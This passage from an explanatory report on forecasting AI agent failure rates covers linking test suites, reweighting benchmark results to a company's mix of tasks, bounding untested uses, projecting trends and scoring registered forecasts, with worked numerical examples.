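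The average covers tasks of every difficulty, and forecast errors are probably smaller on nearly solved tasks. A forecast that misses by 7 points at 50% is off by 0.28 in log-odds. If the log-odds error were the same on nearly solved tasks, a forecast failure rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 0.8% or 1.3%, which is accurate enough for many purposes. However, faulty questions and error floors affect results most on these tasks, so a forecaster would have to check the method's accuracy on them separately.

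Chance accounts for a little of the 7-point mean error. Krumdick and colleagues compared each prediction with a score on 128 questions. If a model's true success rate were 70%, even a forecast of exactly 70% would differ from such a score by about 3 points on average. Removing that noise would lower the mean error only to about 6 points.

Predicting results in WILD was also easier than making most real forecasts. The 112 tasks were new only for the 10 models, since the other 55 had already answered the questions. The researchers divided the models at random rather than by release date, so they did not test whether results from older models predict those of newer ones. They also left reasoning models out of the main analysis and used mostly short tasks, although they found no clear loss of accuracy in a small check where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at length.

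### Defining failure and the population of uses

A projection for a particular use should start by defining the tasks involved and what counts as a failure. Suppose a company gives an agent routine record updates, cases that take several steps, and open-ended investigations. It could count a task as failed if an employee has to correct or redo the work within a week. It also has to decide how to count refusals, requests for help and tasks that nobody could have completed. An average failure rate doesn't show the consequences of failures, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, so the company should record serious failures separately from harmless ones.

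The population of uses is the full set of tasks to which the forecast applies. The company can estimate the share of each kind of task from a random sample of its logs. It should state what the sample leaves out. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so their rates may not hold for either.

The sample should cover several weeks. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the product's instructions may explain some of that variation, but a company that measured for only one week could still mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a trend.

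Outsiders without usage logs can use a substitute such as WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Several benchmarks use only its difficult prompts, whereas OpenAI drew a representative sample to estimate how often misbehavior occurs. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

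### Linking old and new test suites

To measure a trend, the company needs results from several generations of systems on comparable tasks. It should keep a set of anchor tasks private and unchanged, and run them on both old and new systems. If an old system with fixed weights suddenly fails more of the anchor tasks, the test software or the grader has probably changed.

The company will eventually need harder tasks as well. Statistics offices have the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and join the two series there. Testers can join two suites in a similar way if they run some systems on both:

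| System | Failure rate on old suite | Failure rate on new suite |
|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 20% | 45% |
| B | 10% | 30% |
| C (newest) | Not run | 15% |

On the new suite, C's odds of failure are 15/85, or 0.18, and B's are 30/70, or 0.43, so C's odds are 0.41 times B's. If the same ratio holds on the old suite, where B's odds of failure are 10/90, C's would be 0.046, a failure rate of 4.4%. Using A as the link instead gives 5.1%. The difference between the two estimates gives a rough idea of the error in the link. Testers could not estimate that error if they had run only one system on both suites.

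The calculation assumes that systems differ by the same ratio on both suites. This may be false if the new tasks need a different skill, so the company should link each kind of task separately. The linking systems also have to fail reasonably often on both suites, because a ratio based on two or three failures is mostly chance. Errors also compound each time the suite changes. If every link made failure rates look 10% too low, four links would make them look 34% too low. The index by Ho and colleagues combines many overlapping results, so it depends less on any one link.

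### Reweighting the results to match the use

Once the company has corrected the rates for grader error with a human-marked sample, it can combine them:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of use × failure rate on that kind of task)

Suppose half of the test consists of open-ended investigations, but these make up only a twentieth of the company's work:

| Kind of task | Failure rate | Share of test | Points added | Share of use | Points added |
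|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 20% | 0.4 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Several steps | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Open-ended | 40% | 50% | 20.0 | 5% | 2.0 |
| Total | | | **23.4%** | | **5.9%** |

The same agent fails 23.4% of the test but should fail only 5.9% of the company's tasks. This projection holds only if the test tasks of each kind are about as hard as the real ones and employees don't change what they delegate.

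The weights also affect the trend. If the failure rate on open-ended tasks dropped from 40% to 20% and the other rates stayed the same, the test's total would fall by 43%, from 23.4% to 13.4%. The company's would fall by only 17%, from 5.9% to 4.9%.

Reweighting also shows which kinds of task need more testing. If the test has 1,000 tasks in the proportions above, the 5.9% estimate has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the routine tasks, because they make up 70% of use but only 200 of the test tasks. Dividing the same 1,000 tasks into about 500 routine, 380 multi-step and 120 open-ended tasks would shrink the margin to 1.2 points.

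### Bounds for untested uses

Suppose the three kinds of task cover only nine tenths of what the company does, and nobody has tested the agent on the remaining tenth. The tested tasks contribute 0.9 × 5.9%, or 5.3 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. The untested tenth could add between 0 points, if the agent never fails there, and 10 points, if it always does. Without further assumptions, we can say only that the overall failure rate is between 5.3% and 15.3%.

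Giving the untested tenth the average failure rate of the other uses would produce a single figure of 5.9%, but it would hide the lack of data on that tenth. Those uses may be untested because they are unusual or hard to grade, and either would be a reason to expect more failures.

A small test can narrow the bounds. If the agent completes 30 randomly chosen tasks from the untested tenth without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate there is about 10%. The upper bound on the overall failure rate then drops from 15.3% to 6.3%, before allowing for sampling error in the other rates.

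### Projecting the rate with several curves

The company can now project each kind of task separately. Suppose that a year ago the failure rates were 4% on routine tasks, 18% on tasks with several steps and 55% on open-ended ones. The table extends the changes since then in three ways and combines them using the company's current mix of work:

| Assumption | Now | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
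| No further improvement | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Log-odds keep improving at last year's pace | 5.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| The same, with a 1% error floor | 5.9% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The two curves that assume improvement give nearly the same failure rate after one year, but after three years one rate is almost twice the other. If the company needs a failure rate below 1%, it would have to wait a little over three years under the curve without a floor, while the curve with a floor never falls that low. Two years of data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, so the company should report the whole range of projections.

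It could also borrow a rate of improvement from a published trend. The main methods support different uses:

| Method | What it projects | What it assumes | How far ahead it has been tested | Failure rates it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Length of task at 50% or 80% success | Human time tracks difficulty, and growth stays exponential | About a year, with most forecasts too low | 20% to 50% |
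| Error-floor models | A failure rate that stops falling on easy tasks | The floor persists in later systems | Only on held-out tasks, not on later systems | As low as direct tests allow (about 300 clean runs for 1%) |
| Aggregated indices | General capability, which converts to benchmark scores | One ability explains most results, and the links hold | One year, with a forecast slightly too low | Roughly 10% to 90%, on benchmarks in the index |
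| Replayed conversations | Rates of known misbehavior in the next model | Requests stay similar, and the simulation is realistic | One release | Down to about 1 in 200,000 messages, with errors of up to 21 times |

Ho and colleagues ran the one-year test of an aggregated index, projecting forward from September 2024. They made that projection after the year was over, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance. Their forecast for October 2028 will be a better test.

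An index calibrated on a sample of the company's tasks could help project failure rates for open-ended and multi-step tasks, which fail 10% to 40% of the time. It provides little information about routine tasks, which fail only 2% of the time. For those, the company needs to test several generations of systems directly, then check whether the failure rate levels off at a floor.

### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

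Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size but serious enough to matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a particular harmful behavior. The highest probabilities rise predictably as more queries are sampled, so the researchers could forecast how high they would be among up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

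The calculation matters because small risks add up over many queries. If a share s of all queries carries a risk above some limit, then:

chance of at least one such query among n = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If one query in 10,000 is that risky, a service that receives 10,000 queries a day has a 63% chance of getting at least one each day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates from 30% of its 7,725 queries reliably predicted this kind of chance for the other 70%. Those were 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, so real requests would vary more. Both studies forecast how one model will respond to more queries of a similar kind, and neither shows how the risk will change with the next model.

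### Registering and scoring the forecast

Before any results come in, the company should write down the forecast, its range, the definition of failure, the mix of uses, the grader and the dates of the measurement. It should also record a simple rival forecast, such as no change from the current rate. Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts with a formula that rewards accurate probabilities:

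score = −[k × ln p + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] / n

Here p is the forecast failure rate, n is the number of tasks and k is the number that failed. Lower scores are better. Suppose 80 of 1,000 tasks fail:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 8% (the actual rate) | 0.279 |
| 5.9% | 0.282 |
| 23.4% | 0.361 |
| 1% | 0.378 |

The reweighted forecast of 5.9% scores almost as well as the actual rate. The forecast of 1% scores worse than the unweighted benchmark result, although it is closer to the actual rate in percentage points, because the formula heavily penalizes confidence that failures will be rare. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks barely affects the score, so serious failures need separate forecasts.

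The GPT-5.4 forecast shows why the details should be on record. Williams and colleagues registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later noticed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Before they corrected that number, their forecast was slightly better on average than the no-change forecast; afterwards, it was slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant, but without the registered versions readers could not have seen how much the comparison depended on a typing error.

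State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no change to the underlying model. State of AI Report will grade the prediction in 2027. A fair test would give the agent equally difficult new tasks before and after the month, since an easier second set could halve the failure rate by itself.
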